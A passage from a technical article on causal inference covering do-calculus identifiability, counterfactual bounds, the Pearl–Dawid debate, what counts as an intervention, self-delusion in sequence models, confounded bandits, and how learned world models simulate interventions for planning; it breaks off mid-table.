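All three rules still apply when there are other interventions and observations. For the drug, the derivation first splits P(y | do(x)) by blood pressure into terms P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). The drug doesn't affect the earlier blood pressure reading, so Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). Conditioning on that reading blocks the back-door path, so Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). Summing P(y | x, z) P(z) over z gives the adjustment formula.

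With these rules, an analyst can also estimate some effects when no back-door adjustment works. Suppose a hidden factor affects both who takes a drug and who survives, but the drug acts only by changing the level of a hormone, which the hidden factor doesn't influence directly. The analyst can then estimate the drug's effect on the hormone from the records without bias, and the hormone's effect on survival by adjusting for who took the drug. Chaining the two effects, a method called "front-door" adjustment, gives the drug's effect on survival without measuring the hidden factor.

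An effect is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If no hidden factor affects more than one variable in the model, every Layer 2 quantity is identifiable from observational data. With hidden confounders, only some are. Several research groups have proved that the do-calculus is complete, meaning that its three rules can derive any effect that is identifiable from the diagram and the available observations and experiments. If the rules can't derive an effect, at least two SCMs fit both the diagram and the data but give different values for the effect, so identifying it requires more data or stronger assumptions.

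Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which a treatment affects an outcome and a hidden factor affects both. Half of the patients take the treatment, and 25% of them live, compared with 80% of the untreated. Two SCMs with the same diagram produce these same records but give different results for compulsory treatment. In one, all of the untreated patients would have lived with the treatment, so 62.5% of the population would live if everyone were treated. In the other, only a quarter of the untreated would have lived with it, so 25% of the population would live.

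### Why Layer 3 needs more than a diagram

Even a correct diagram and a perfect trial are usually not enough to answer counterfactual questions. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial that assigns doses between 0 and 10 at random and measures a health score. The average score at dose t is m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), and individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The diagram is a single arrow from dose to score. Alice got a dose of 4 and scored 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. The counterfactual question is what she would have scored on a dose of 6, where the average is 9.7.

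In one SCM, the score is m(t) + U, where U is a background factor specific to the patient. Alice's U is −2.8, so she would have scored 6.9. In another SCM, the score is m(t) + U for doses below 5 and m(t) − U for doses above 5. Under this second SCM, she would have scored 12.6, because patients who do unusually badly on a low dose do unusually well on a high one. The scatter is symmetrical, so both SCMs predict the same distribution of scores at every dose and cannot be distinguished by any trial that gives each patient one dose. The diagram shows that the dose and a background factor determine the score, but not how they combine.

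The first SCM is an additive noise model, a popular type in which every patient keeps the same rank at every dose. De Lara points out that adopting this form settles all the counterfactuals. The choice is reasonable if there is reason to think ranks persist, but a good fit to the trial data isn't such a reason, because the other SCM fits equally well.

Researchers who don't want to assume a form can calculate bounds. The earlier bounds for the relatives' question, 0 and 7.2%, relied on a trial, but the diagram can replace the trial because adjustment gives the 25% survival rate under compulsory treatment. Knowing every patient's blood pressure raised the lower bound to 1.5% because every treated patient with hypertension lives, so the untreated patients with hypertension who died would all have lived with the drug.

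Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single value. One is monotonicity, for example that a treatment never harms anyone. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, discusses a person who takes an aspirin, recovers from a headache and asks whether the aspirin was responsible. Suppose a trial finds that headaches go away for 80% of people with aspirin and 50% without. If aspirin never prolongs a headache, then of every 80 people who recover with aspirin, 50 would have recovered anyway, so the probability that the aspirin was responsible is 30/80, or 37.5%. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 37.5% to 62.5%.

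Data can refute monotonicity. In the drug example, "the drug never harms" fails because compulsory treatment lowers survival from 40% to 25%, and "the drug never saves" fails because compulsory treatment raises survival from 70% to 100% among patients with hypertension. But a false assumption can also fit all the data. Suppose the analyst assumes only that the drug never saves patients with normal blood pressure. The answer to the relatives' question is then 1.5%, but the true answer is 2.2%, because a few resistant patients with normal blood pressure would also have been saved.

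Knowing the form of the equations can help even more. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that every counterfactual is identifiable in linear models. If Y = aX + U, an analyst can find a from an experiment, then use the observed X and Y for a particular case to calculate U. With a and U known, the analyst can calculate what Y would have been in that case for any other value of X. The difficulty is justifying the assumption that the model is linear.

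### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid argues in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000) that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action, and proposes Bayesian decision analysis instead, which compares the probable consequences of the available actions. The health official in the drug example could choose between 25%, 40% and 47.1% survival without asking what would have happened to any particular patient.

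Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are relevant to questions about the causes of a past event, such as the relatives' question, but warns that the answers may remain ambiguous even without statistical uncertainty. The inert and reversing models illustrate this, because no trial can tell them apart.

Pearl replies that the warning is either empty or contradictory. If a conclusion has no practical consequences, it doesn't matter that it rests on a wrong assumption. If it does have consequences, they test the assumption, as the next headache tests a claim about aspirin. But a conclusion can have practical consequences that don't test the assumption behind it. A court that blames a death on a treatment may bankrupt the manufacturer, and later events may never show whether the verdict was right.

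Pearl's other reply is more persuasive. He accepts that questions should be testable, but not that every term in the analysis must refer to something observable, a rule he thinks would also exclude negative numbers. Researchers can use unobservable quantities as intermediate steps and still reach a testable result. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* adds that researchers need the theory of counterfactuals to find out which counterfactuals data can determine. For example, the earlier calculation that 59.7% of the treated patients would have lived without the drug needed only records and a trial.

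The dispute has continued. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds Dawid's framework compatible with causal graphs in many respects. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, responds that Pearl has misunderstood it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid complains that people call hypothetical forecasts "counterfactual", but concedes, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

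The sharpest disagreement is about medical decisions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". In Mueller and Pearl's example, counterfactual analysis showed that the drug kills 21% of men, although it raises their overall survival. This figure doesn't change the decision of a doctor who knows only that the patient is a man and wants to maximise his chance of survival, but it matters to someone who considers killing a patient worse than failing to save one.

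Some criticism concerns particular assumptions. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects to the common assumption that the background factors of different variables are independent, because it is untestable and makes some quantities identifiable that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could determine. Dawid disliked the determinism of Pearl's equations, which he called fatalistic. That objection may now be weaker, since *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) reports two recent definitions of counterfactual probabilities that apply directly to models with probabilistic causal links.

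### Which actions count as interventions

Bareinboim and colleagues note that layer 2 also has doubters, such as the philosopher Tim Maudlin, and answer that all three layers exist once one accepts that an SCM can represent the domain. But an SCM specifies only what follows from do(x), and someone still has to decide which real actions count as do(x). *Causal Inference* gives obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment. A person can stop being obese through exercise, surgery or a wasting illness, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect on the heart.

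Even when a variable is well defined, some ways of changing it don't show what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, due to the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, that an action must meet to count as an intervention on X when testing whether X causes Y. The action must alone determine the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving patients a drug does if they recover because they expect to. Nor can the action have a cause that affects Y by such a route. Someone who sets a barometer's needle according to the air pressure violates this condition, because air pressure also affects storms, and may find that the needle predicts storms even when moved by hand. Finally, the action must not change the other causes of Y.

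Researchers can apply these conditions without already knowing the effect of X on Y, because none of the conditions refers to it. But researchers do need causal knowledge about the action itself. A coin toss helps meet the third condition and a dummy pill helps meet the second, which is why a good trial doesn't need a model of the disease.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that a causal model can't be proved wrong if researchers use it to decide which actions count as interventions. In their opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia concludes that he must have also intervened on A, and tells him to try again. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she takes it as proof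 that she was right.

Sofia's rule seems natural. An action counts as an intervention on B if it sets B correctly, leaves the model's other mechanisms as they were and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every model that fits the observational data also passes every possible experimental test. They also prove that the rule is the only one to satisfy four plausible requirements:

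- An action that produces exactly the results of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies the diagram rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

So researchers have to give up at least one of these to make a model testable. For example, they could give up the first and accept only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its causes. An action that looks like a partial intervention then counts against the model.

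In the drug example, the official could announce beforehand that delivering the pills to every patient counts as do(X = 1). If only 15% of the patients then survive, the prediction of 25% was wrong. If the official instead waits for the result, they can protect any model from any result by saying that the patients must have skipped doses and so the action wasn't really do(X = 1).

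## Intervening by acting in the world

An agent can run trials like the hospital's coin toss in its own environment. It performs an experiential intervention when it sets a variable by acting and then observes what follows. The environment's mechanisms produce the effect, so the agent does not need to calculate it.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) breaks such an experiment into physical steps. Suppose an automated prescriber takes over from the physicians in the drug example. It picks a patient at random and tosses a coin to decide whether the patient gets the drug. The coin replaces the physicians' rule, so blood pressure no longer influences the treatment. The patient's response then depends on the treatment, their resistance and other background factors, and the prescriber records whether they lived. If the coin toss assigned the drug, the record is one random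 draw from P(Y | do(X = 1)).

An agent learns little from a single intervention. After 100 treated patients, the observed survival rate will typically be about 4 percentage points away from the true rate of 25%, and reducing the typical error to 1 point takes about 1,900 patients. Halving the error always takes four times as many interventions. Chang (2026) proves in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that an agent's estimates converge on the true distribution at this rate, provided that the agent can observe the outcome, the environment doesn't change in the meantime, and the agent's actions really are interventions.

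### When an action counts as do(x)

Chang gives two conditions for that last proviso. The first, "actuator independence", is that the value of X depends only on the agent's control signal, not on X's usual causes or background factors. The second is that every other mechanism stays the same when the agent sets X. If both hold, the distribution of Y after the physical action equals P(y | do(x)). This theorem nearly restates the do-operator's definition, but it is useful because an agent can check these conditions before acting, instead of deciding afterwards whether the action counted as an intervention.

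Suppose the prescriber stops using the coin and gives the drug to every patient with hypertension. All of its treated patients live, so it records 100% survival, but the true rate under do(X = 1) is 25%. The control signal now carries information about the symptom, and through it about resistance. Each treatment was still an intervention on that patient, but the outcomes are samples from P(Y | do(X = 1), hypertension). The data are still useful if the prescriber recorded the blood pressure that decided each case. If it reacts to something it doesn't record, it is in no better a position than an analyst with the physicians' files.

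The other condition can fail even when the agent sets exactly the value it chose. Chang lists database writes, code execution and calls to other programs among the actions that satisfy actuator independence. But suppose a software agent wants to know whether a larger memory limit makes a server faster. Changing the limit requires a restart, which also clears a backlog of stalled requests, so the server speeds up even if the limit makes no difference. To separate the effect of the limit from that of the restart, the agent could restart some servers without changing their limit, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

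### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Of the people the physicians treat, 74.1% are resistant, so an observer who sees them give someone the drug learns that the patient is probably resistant. If the prescriber decides by coin toss instead, the probability that a treated patient is resistant stays at 25%. An agent that confuses the two cases will draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this "self-delusion" and show how it arises in sequence models such as language models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it.

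In the smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without data on where the prize was, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. These predictions are sound, since anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can be sure that the prize is in it.

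Now the model has to act, and it does so by sampling what the expert would do. Say it opens box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that P(prize | box 1) = 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. But nobody told the model where the prize is, so its choice contains no information about that. The correct calculation leaves the probabilities of the two arrangements as they were:

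P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Opening the box corrects this mistake at once. In longer interactions the mistake can persist despite contrary results, as Ortega and colleagues show with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent tries to imitate this expert without knowing which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% probability of being the best.

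Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts. A loss has probability 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if it isn't, so the probability that arm 3 is the best falls to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.077.

If the agent treats the pull as evidence, it also multiplies each term by the probability that the expert would have pulled arm 3, and gets

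(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.333.

An agent that treats its own pull as evidence can lose and still become more confident in the arm. Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The agents that treated their pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. One of those two pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five of its twenty pulls. The agents that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

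A language model faces the same problem when it continues a conversation. The text contains sentences a person wrote, which are evidence of what that person knew, alongside sentences the model generated, which are not. A model that doesn't distinguish between them will treat its own guesses as evidence. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it to tacos. They add that training a model on text it generated earlier would only confirm its biases.

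The delusion arises only when a hidden factor influenced the expert, and if the model's observations soon reveal that factor, the two ways of updating give nearly the same result. Otherwise, the remedy is a different kind of training, which Ortega and colleagues call "counterfactual teaching". The agent takes its own action, and the expert then shows what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the agent for having given the expert's action a low probability, but keeps the agent's own action in the history. The agent thus learns to predict an expert's next move after a series of uninformed moves.

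This requires an expert who is available during training. Recordings alone aren't enough, because they don't show what would have followed once the agent departs from the recorded action. The agent also can't switch to a recording that starts with its own action, since the hidden factor may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open in 2021, and later work on imitation has solved part of it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a complete graphical criterion for when an agent can match an expert by copying recorded behaviour, even though the expert may have seen things the agent can't. The criterion requires a causal diagram, so it still depends on assumptions about the hidden factors.

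### Where reinforcement learning belongs

Reinforcement learning is usually placed at Layer 2, which is right for online learning, where the agent acts on its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and observes the results. In off-policy learning, the agent learns from a log of what someone else did. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee class online learning as "do" and off-policy learning as "see", because the off-policy agent only observes the logged actions.

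The paper illustrates the difference with an invented store whose stock is either empty or full. A manager decides each day whether to order goods, and the day's profit is 0 or 1. A hidden factor, which the paper describes as operating errors, affects both the order and the profit. The following table shows the averages calculated from the paper's equations.

| Stock | Order placed? | Average profit in the manager's log | Average profit if the agent decides |
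|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Empty | Yes | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Full | No | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Full | Yes | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The agent's best policy is to order only when the store is full, which earns 0.82 a day. This makes no commercial sense because the equations are artificial. In the log, orders appear to make no difference to the day's profit, because the hidden factor always leads the manager to the less profitable choice for that day.

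Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and expected rewards. Both profit columns fit this format, and the format doesn't show which layer the numbers come from. An agent that plans in a model learned from the log will therefore choose its actions using the wrong column.

Logs avoid this defect if the earlier policy chose actions at random or based only on variables in the log. The agent can then recover the effects of actions by adjustment, as the hospital did with blood pressure. An artificial agent's own old logs often meet this condition, because its designers know its inputs and can store them. Logs of human behaviour are riskier because people may act on information that the log lacks. A driver may brake because a child is about to run into the road, and if the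 car's camera missed the child, the log will show only braking followed by accidents.

The store's manager is wrong so reliably that an agent could earn 0.90 instead of 0.82 by waiting for his decision each day and then doing the opposite. To discover this, the agent has to know what the manager intended to do and see what happens when someone does something else.

### The casino bandit

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, turned this idea into an experimental method. In their example, a casino has two slot machines with lights that blink half the time, and half of the gamblers are drunk, independently of the lights. The casino has learned that the blinking and the drunkenness together determine which machine a gambler picks, but the gamblers don't know this. Its machines sense whether a player is drunk and adjust their payout rates.

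| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's natural choice | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Steady | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally common. Gamblers who pick machine 1 are in the first and last rows, so they win 15% of the time on average. Gamblers who pick machine 2 also win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors randomly assign gamblers from the floor to machines and find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the average of its whole column. The casino therefore passes the inspection, even though gamblers who choose their own machines win half as often as the law requires.

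The machines look equally good in both the records and the trial. An agent trying to win therefore does no better with a standard bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option pays best, than it would by choosing at random.

Counterfactual randomisation adds one step to the trial. The experimenter stops each gambler who is about to play, notes the intended machine, and then tosses a coin to decide which machine the gambler will use. Gamblers who intended to play machine 1 win 15% of the time if the coin sends them to machine 1, and 45% of the time (the average of 50% and 40%) if it sends them to machine 2. The figures are reversed for gamblers who intended to play machine 2. The best strategy is therefore to notice which machine one wants to play and use the other. The natural choice is the worse one in every row of the table, so even a player who could see everything the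 casino sees would win no more than 45% of the time.

The 45% is a Layer 3 quantity, the probability of winning on one machine among people who would have chosen the other, which has the form P(y_x | x'). With two machines, it also follows from the records and the ordinary trial. The trial's 30% win rate for machine 1 is an average over two equal groups. People who intended to play it win 15% of the time, so those who didn't must win 45% of the time. The earlier 59.7% for the physicians' treated patients came from the same kind of subtraction. With three machines, subtraction gives only an average over the two groups who intended to play something else, so the experimenter needs to know people's intentions to find the rate for each group.

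In Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's simulations of 1,000 rounds, a standard algorithm called Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer rounds than the best possible play, as expected from a win rate of 30% instead of 45%. A version that used the intended machine as an additional input won about 11 fewer. A version that also started from the casino's records, and favoured whichever machine was ahead for that intention, won about 1 fewer, so most of the improvement came from recording the intention.

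The method only helps if hidden factors influence the intention. If all of an artificial agent's inputs are recorded, its intention adds no information to them. The method is more promising for a system that takes over decisions from people. In the drug example, an ordinary trial favours a ban. But if the researchers ask the physician for the intended prescription before each coin toss, they will find, as the full SCM showed earlier, that each group of patients does better with what the physician intended. The best policy that uses only the intention is therefore to let the physicians decide. In the casino example, the same procedure led to the opposite advice.

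Whether this experiment reaches Layer 3 depends on the model. If the intention and the action are separate variables, the 45% is P(y | do(x), intention), a Layer 2 quantity. It belongs to Layer 3 only if the model has a single variable for the choice, with the gambler's natural choice and the imposed one as two values of that variable. Either way, the experiment is possible because a person can intend one thing and then do another in the same round.

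### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim work out which distributions such methods can sample. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions lets an agent draw random samples from it under any SCM with the assumed diagram. Realizability differs from identifiability, which means that a quantity can be calculated from other data.

The main restriction is the physical assumption that a case, such as one patient or one round of a game, can go through each mechanism at most once. A patient who has responded to a drug can't go back and respond to not having taken it. Giving an antidote and testing again wouldn't help, because the patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime, which would in effect make them a different patient.

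Raghavan and Bareinboim derive a simple criterion from this assumption. It involves listing every variable that has to take a value before the quantities in question are settled, along with the conditions under which it takes that value. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the distribution. Otherwise, an agent can sample the distribution if it can intervene separately on each input to each mechanism.

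To sample P(y_x | x'), an agent needs both the choice it would naturally make and the outcome under x. It runs its decision mechanism once to produce an intended choice, records that choice, overrides it with x, and lets the outcome mechanism run once. It then keeps the cases in which the intended choice was x'.

P(y_x | x', y') also requires the outcome y' that followed from the natural choice x'. If x and x' differ, the outcome mechanism would have to run twice for the same case, once with each. The relatives in the drug example asked this kind of question, so no experiment can sample the answer. For the same reason, no experiment can sample a patient's outcomes with and without treatment as a pair. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and have long treated it as a basic fact, but here it follows from the more general assumption.

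Some distributions that refer to two conflicting conditions do pass the test. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a college that uses one program to screen applications for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. The college wants to know how often applicants of one race would pass the admission screening but be refused aid, and whether this would change if the application indicated a different race to the aid program only. If the applicant's name is the only sign of race in the application, the college can show each program a different name. Each program runs once, so the two results together are a sample from the joint distribution.

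In simulations, nearly half of 1,000 classifiers trained to satisfy fairness measures from Layer 2 still discriminated by more than 5% on the Layer 3 measure. Classifiers trained on the Layer 3 measure nearly always met the requirement. But the method would fail if a human reader first summarised each application for both programs, because the reader would have to summarise the same application twice, each time without having seen the other name.

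An agent can also use these additional samples to make better decisions. In another example from the same paper, someone wants to stay within a daily limit on social media, but the platform exploits her habits. If she follows her inclination to use the phone or the desktop computer, she succeeds on 65% of days. Choosing a device based on an ordinary randomised trial raises this to 70%, and taking her inclination into account raises it to 75%. She reaches 80% by also logging in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisement appears before deciding which device to use for the rest of the evening.

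All of this assumes that the agent can carry out the required steps. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* stresses that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined without being available to an experimenter. It starts from a list of the interventions an agent can perform and uses the causal diagram to discard those that duplicate others or can't be the best, so the agent doesn't waste rounds on them.

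The assumption that a mechanism runs only once is more accurate for patients than for software. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) considers an artificial agent that collects a red reward when the right-hand gate is open. To find out whether the agent would have done the same if the left-hand gate had been open instead, an analyst with access to the internals of both the agent and its environment can reset the episode, switch which gate is open and watch. The reset must also restore the background factors, including any random numbers, for the result to apply to that particular episode. Without access to the internals, the analyst has to rely on knowledge of similar agents.

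### What acting costs

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl note that experiments usually cost more than observation. The number of samples needed also grows with the detail of the question. An ordinary trial of ten slot machines requires estimating ten payout rates, but a trial that also separates players by the machine they intended to play requires estimating a hundred, one for each combination of intended and assigned machine. An experimenter interested in only one combination has to discard most of the rounds.

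Acting can also harm those it affects. Estimating the survival rate under compulsory treatment to within about 1 percentage point takes about 1,900 treated patients, and about 285 more of them will die than if none had received the drug. A well-run trial would stop once the drug looked clearly worse than no treatment, and would produce a less precise estimate as a result. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has no such safeguard unless its designers add one, and it can't know before its first attempts which actions are dangerous.

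Finally, an action can change or destroy the thing it tests. A patient who has taken the drug is no longer an untreated patient, and a casino that notices an experiment may change its machines, so the results no longer describe the current environment. An agent could delete a company's only database to learn whether the company can recover from losing it, but the answer would come too late to prevent the loss.

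## Simulating an intervention inside a model

An agent that has a model of the company's systems can delete the database in the model instead. This is a simulated intervention, and the procedure is much the same for every kind of model:

1. Start with a model and a description of the current state.
2. Replace one of the model's mechanisms with a fixed value, or supply an action as input.
3. Run the model forward.
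4. Read off the outcome and score it.

The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 for each action it is considering, then carries out the one with the best score.

With the full SCM of the drug example, the automated prescriber could simulate both treatment options before every prescription. For a patient with hypertension, it keeps only the patient types that have hypertension and runs the equations twice. All of them live under X ← 1 and 70% live under X ← 0, so it prescribes the drug. By the same comparison, it leaves patients with normal blood pressure untreated. This is the policy with 47.1% survival from the earlier adjustment, and the prescriber finds it without experimenting on anyone.

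A computer can also run the equations for 1,900 patients, the number the real experiment needed, in a fraction of a second. Extra runs make the estimate more precise by reducing random error, but they don't correct errors caused by wrong equations.

### Overriding the steps of a program

Many simulators are programs that carry out steps in order. *From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines an intervention on such a program as setting a variable to a chosen value at the start of the run and ignoring every later instruction to change it.

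In one of Icard's examples, a tortoise starts a race one square ahead of a hare and advances one square per step. At each step the hare stays put with probability 3/4, and otherwise jumps between one and seven squares. The hare catches up by the second step with probability 0.36. If someone overrides the program so that the hare stands on square 1 after the first step, the hare needs a jump of at least two squares to catch up at the second, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7, or 0.21. Observing the hare on square 1 would give the same probability, because no hidden factor affects both jumps. In the drug example, resistance is such a factor, so observing and intervening give different probabilities.

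Programs can handle some questions that are awkward for an SCM with a fixed list of variables. Suppose every student at an exam has a pencil, and we ask whether they would all still have one if five more students had come. A program can create the extra students while it runs. The answer is yes if the program includes a rule that supplies a pencil for each student, and may be no if there happened to be enough pencils.

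The order of the steps can also matter. In another of Icard's examples, Bea and Cam would each like to help their neighbour Alf if he gets into trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. The program has four steps:

- If Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't going, Bea decides to go.
- If Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't going, Cam decides to go.
- Bea goes if she has decided to.
- Cam goes if he has decided to.

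If Alf is in trouble, both neighbours, Bea and Cam, decide to go before either has left, so both go. If Alf is in trouble and "Bea is going" is also held true from the start, the second step no longer applies, and Cam stays at home.

This can't happen in an SCM without loops. If setting A makes B and C true, then setting both A and B leaves C true, because fixing a variable at the value it already has doesn't change the equations' solution. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, prove that the logic of interventions on programs is strictly weaker than that of structural equations, so some inferences that are valid for SCMs fail for programs. They also prove that no general method can determine whether an overridden program will finish with a given result.

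The conflict disappears if the program has separate variables for Bea's position at each moment. Ibeling and Icard accept this but think it is too strict to always require this detail, partly because users may not know the internal order of steps. For example, a neural network that generates images might produce a blue sky and clouds when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. An agent choosing an action, however, needs to specify the timing, because "Bea is going" describes two different interventions depending on whether she leaves before or after Cam decides.

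### World models from Dyna to LeWM

Usually nobody has written the equations or the program, so the agent has to learn a model from data. This learned model, called a world model, predicts the next state or observation s' from the current state s and an action a, written P(s' | s, a). To simulate several steps, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls the result a "rollout" and reserves "trajectory" for a sequence that happened in the real environment.

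*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1990) turned this into an algorithm for reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a Dyna agent acts, uses the result to improve its estimates of how good each action is, and stores the result in its model. It then picks a state and action it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and learns from the prediction as if it were new experience. The agent can repeat this simulated step many times for each real one.

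Dyna's early models were little more than tables of past results. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) describes how later systems replaced the tables with neural networks. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn a task entirely inside a simulation generated by its own model. The Dreamer systems extended this approach to a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level without access to the rules, using a model that predicts only what planning requires and doesn't reconstruct the board's appearance.

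The term "world model" now covers much more than this. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) criticizes using the same name for a video generator whose flames are beautiful but physically impossible and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly. It sorts the field into renderers, simulators and planners. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, released in October 2026, generates photorealistic worlds from text and images, and users can explore and change these worlds in real time. A planner needs a model that predicts the consequences of actions correctly, which realistic images don't guarantee.

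LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Lucas Maes and colleagues published in 2026, is a small system for planning. Its encoder turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers, called the "latent state". Its predictor takes the recent latent states and an action, and outputs the next latent state. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the encoding of the image that came next. The encoder could make this distance zero by giving every image the same 192 numbers, so training includes a second term that prevents this. Systems that predict encodings instead of pixels are known as joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

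One of LeWM's test tasks is Push-T, in which an agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner receives an image of the finished task. It draws many random sequences of actions, runs each through the predictor, and scores it by how close the final latent state comes to the encoding of the target image. It keeps the best sequences, draws similar ones, and repeats the process several times before the agent moves. In terms of the procedure above, each sequence is a series of simulated interventions, and each score depends on the predictor giving the effects of the actions it receives.

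### When a predictor gives the effect of an action

A predictor learns P(s' | s, a), which is a Layer 1 quantity if the training data are records of someone else's behaviour. The planner needs P(s' | s, do(a)). Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives three standard conditions under which the two are equal:

- *Consistency.* The outcome recorded after an action is the one that would follow if the planner chose that action.
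- *Exchangeability.* Among cases that look the same to the model, the choice of action is unrelated to how the outcome would respond to each action. A common cause of action and outcome that the data leave out usually violates this.
- *Positivity.* In every state the planner considers, the data contain every action it considers.

Dyna agents usually meet the second condition because they learn from their own actions, but recordings of people often don't, as in the store manager's log. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant factor can be too expensive or impossible.

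Yu proves that each of the last two conditions can fail on its own. If a common cause goes unrecorded, two environments can produce identical data but differ in an action's effect, even when every action is well represented. With no hidden causes, they can still differ in the effect of an action that nobody took.

The second problem is easy to overlook because a neural network produces a prediction for any input, including combinations that never occurred. Suppose the physicians had always followed their rule, treating every patient with hypertension and nobody else. The records would show 100% survival among the treated and 30.7% among the untreated. A network in which survival depends only on blood pressure would fit these records perfectly, and so would one in which it depends only on the drug. A planner using the second network would predict that everyone survives compulsory treatment,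 but 75% would die.

Learning the effects of actions is harder when the training video doesn't record the actions. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), the first Genie, in 2024, learned interactive environments from video without action labels, so it had to infer which changes an action could produce. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) recommends testing such models by substituting actions and checking the result, because a plausible continuation of a video isn't evidence about interventions.

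### Planning from the physicians' records

In the drug example, suppose an agent trains a model on the physicians' records, which contain only the treatment and whether the patient lived. With enough data, the model predicts 74.1% survival for treated patients and 32.0% for untreated ones. The agent runs both actions in the model, compares the results and treats everyone. The actual survival rate is 25%, the lowest of any policy considered so far.

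The usual check, testing the model on records held back from training, wouldn't have revealed the problem. In those records, 74.1% of treated patients live, as predicted, because the same physicians chose the treatments. The prediction fails only when the agent starts choosing them.

If the records include blood pressure, all three conditions hold, for the same reasons that the adjustment worked. The agent then treats only patients with hypertension, and 47.1% survive, compared with 44.2% under the physicians whose records it learned from. The agent does better because it doesn't make the exceptions that they made.

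An agent could also use the records to imitate the physicians. If it could see patients' blood pressure, it would match the physicians' 44.2% survival rate. Without blood pressure, it could only copy how often they prescribe, and would give the drug to a random 29% of patients. Survival would then be 0.29 × 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.40, or about 35.7%.

| Method | Blood pressure recorded | Blood pressure missing |
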